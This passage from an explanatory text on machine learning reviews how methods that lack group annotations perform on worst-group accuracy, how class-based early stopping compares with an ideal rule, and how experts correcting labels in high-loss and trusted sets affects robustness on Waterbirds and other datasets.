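Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets. When nobody has annotated the groups, even for validation, methods that normally use groups treat each class as a group. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of some of the methods in this setting, averaged over the 12 datasets.

| Method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| DFR, balanced by class | 66.2% |
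| Last layer retrained on balanced classes (CRT) | 66.1% |
| Group DRO over classes | 64.5% |
| Resampling classes | 64.3% |
| JTT | 60.1% |
| ERM | 59.9% |
| Focal loss | 57.9% |
| CVaR | 57.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 52.9% |

The best of the four methods that find hard examples from a model's losses or errors did 0.2 points better than ERM, while every method that balances classes did at least four points better. In this comparison, the class label was more useful than the loss for finding neglected examples.

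DFR's lead comes partly from Waterbirds, where it reached 89.0%, compared with 76.3% for CRT. DFR normally refits its last layer on validation images. The backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are balanced within each class, so balancing the classes also balances the groups.

Class labels can replace some group labels in tuning too. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared rules for when to stop training against an ideal rule that always picks the best worst-group test accuracy. Stopping at the highest worst-class validation accuracy gave a worst-group test accuracy 1.8 points below the ideal on average. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left it 15.0 points below on average, and 30.9 points below on the CheXpert chest X-rays.

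Worst-class accuracy may not reveal a spurious correlation if the validation data also contain it. If the validation set had the same group proportions as the Waterbirds training set, a rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of landbirds and 95% of waterbirds. Someone would have to notice the problem and collect images that break the pattern.

### Correcting labels instead of changing weights

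An expert who checks high-loss examples can correct wrong labels, which reweighting leaves in the data. In the invented dataset from the first section, an expert who checked the 300 examples with the highest loss would correct all 200 wrong labels and confirm the 100 rare cases, which would then be safe to upweight.

Real rankings are less accurate. With the best signal in Li and colleagues' test on skin lesions, an expert who checked the 1,000 most suspicious images would find about 480 errors, compared with about 100 in 1,000 images chosen at random.

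Each check can yield a much larger gain when label errors are systematic. Jo and colleagues corrected three misclassified species in Waterbirds, which an expert could do with three decisions. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 3.5 points higher with the corrected labels.

Checking only high-loss examples would miss some harmful label errors. If a waterbird on land is labeled "landbird", the wrong label matches the background. A network that relies on the background then has a low loss on that image, so the expert would not check it. These errors also remove images from the rarest group.

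A wrong label in the trusted set can reduce accuracy more than a wrong training label. Flipping 30% of the class labels in POTER's trusted set lowered its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 8.4 points, from 90.9% to 82.5%. Flipping 30% of the training labels lowered it by 5.6 points. The first test involved about 180 wrong labels and the second about 1,440, so each wrong label in the trusted set lowered accuracy about 12 times as much. This ratio is specific to POTER, which derives all its weights from the trusted set, and the second test used a differently balanced trusted set. For a method of this kind, an expert with limited time should check the trusted set first.
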